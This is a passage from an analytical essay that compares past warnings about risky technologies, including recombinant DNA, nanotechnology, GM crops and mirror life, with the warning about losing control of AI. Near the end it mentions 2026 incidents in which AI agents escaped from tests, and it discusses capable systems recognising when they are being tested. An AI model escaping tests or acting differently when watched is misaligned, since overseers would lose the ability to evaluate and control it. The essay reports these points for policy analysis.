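| Mirror life | Biologists, including some pursuing it | Only for separate molecules | Mostly public funders | A few laboratories in several countries | A distant goal | Written rule, with work reportedly stopped |
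| Biased face-analysis software | Buolamwini and Gebru | Yes, with test photographs | Mostly companies | A handful of companies | New versions of a product | Changed practice at the companies first named |
| Loss of control of AI | Independent writers, later developers | In part | Mostly companies | A few leading developers | Delay in a competitive market | Rule with a penalty |

Measurable harm seems to have helped less than one might expect. Doctors could count sick asbestos workers, yet Britain took 33 years to regulate the dust, while biologists paused DNA experiments that had hurt nobody. The outcomes fit better with how much people had to give up and whether anyone could refuse the technology. Researchers lost little by giving up mirror life. GM crops were expensive to give up, but European shoppers and governments could reject them. Researchers would have had to abandon whole lines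 of work to heed the warning about self-copying machines, and nobody who controlled their funding supported it.

The patterns in these ten cases can't prove what caused the outcomes. Even if each of the five features between the warning and its result had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, so at least 22 would be unseen. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each case ended, which can influence a judgement such as "in part".

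The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because people remember warnings that led to action. Suppose insurers backed 100 warnings and researchers acted on 20. If historians wrote about all 20 successes but only 5 of the 80 failures, readers would see a success rate of 80 per cent instead of 20. The European Environment Agency gave contributors to its 2013 volume seven set questions to make their chapters consistent. This makes the cases easier to compare but can't correct for the cases left out.

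Searching for more cases helps only a little. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two occasions, and several possible others, when scientists called for a halt to their own research until they could meet to discuss it. AI Impacts, a research project, lists the physicist Leó Szilárd among people who acted early against a danger. He applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, to keep it secret from 1936. People might have forgotten the patent if nobody had built the atomic bomb.

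The cases also influenced one another. Nanotechnology officials studied risks early because they had watched the conflict over GM crops, and both AI researchers and the biologists worried about mirror life went back to Asilomar. The ten cases therefore provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

### Four ways in which AI is different

The NIH could enforce its DNA rules because it paid for most of the research. Governments still supplied about 46 per cent of the money for nanotechnology research in 2008. The leading AI developers raise their own money, so no public funder can attach a safety condition to most of their work. A law could impose such conditions instead, and Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips as governments control nuclear material.

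A rule ought to be easier to negotiate because few developers would have to agree, but they compete closely, and each could lose business by waiting. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Secrecy would not necessarily give the leading developer more time. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, concluded from Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project.

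The DNA rules began strict, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. AI rules may have to become stricter as models become more capable, which developers are less likely to welcome. AI also changes quickly. New York's governor signed the state's AI law in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Bengio and colleagues estimate that before then, downloadable models could match the best models available when the law was signed.

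The last difference is that the central warning about AI is hard to test. Toxicologists could inject nanotubes into a few mice, but this warning concerns systems more capable than the people trying to control them. Good behaviour by a weaker system is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave, especially if the stronger one can recognise a test, and a full-scale test could itself cause the disaster. The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can escape from tests, but not whether people would regain control of a far more capable system. Biologists faced a similar problem with mirror life and stopped anyway, but they had much less to lose by stopping.

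### Is the warning shrinking to what people can measure?

In 2004 the British academies accepted the part of the nanotechnology warning that toxicologists could test and dismissed the rest as fiction. AI shows signs of the same pattern. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complained that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate about machines smarter than people. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites", and other critics confused the argument with films about malevolent robots. Drexler had received similar treatment. Also in 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned the warning into research problems, such as how to keep a robot from breaking a vase, and largely set the extreme scenarios aside.

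The binding rules are also narrow. The American state laws mainly cover published frameworks and incident reports, and developers test for dangers they can measure, such as help with biological weapons. Developers do not have to show that people could control a system more capable than humans. Hansen and colleagues warned of a similar gap in nanotechnology, where researchers who study only the agreed uncertainties may miss a danger because nobody has asked the right question.

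But the broader warning about AI has not become an object of ridicule, as the warning about grey goo had by 2004. The heads of the leading AI companies discuss extinction publicly, governments meeting at Bletchley Park named problems of control among AI's risks, and most of the experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

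So far, the warning about AI has narrowed much more in the rules than in the discussion, whereas in nanotechnology it narrowed in both. OpenAI's proposal could bring the rules closer to the discussion by turning the broader warning into a limit on what companies may build. But a limit needs a measurement, and a poor choice, such as pretraining loss alone, could narrow the warning again.
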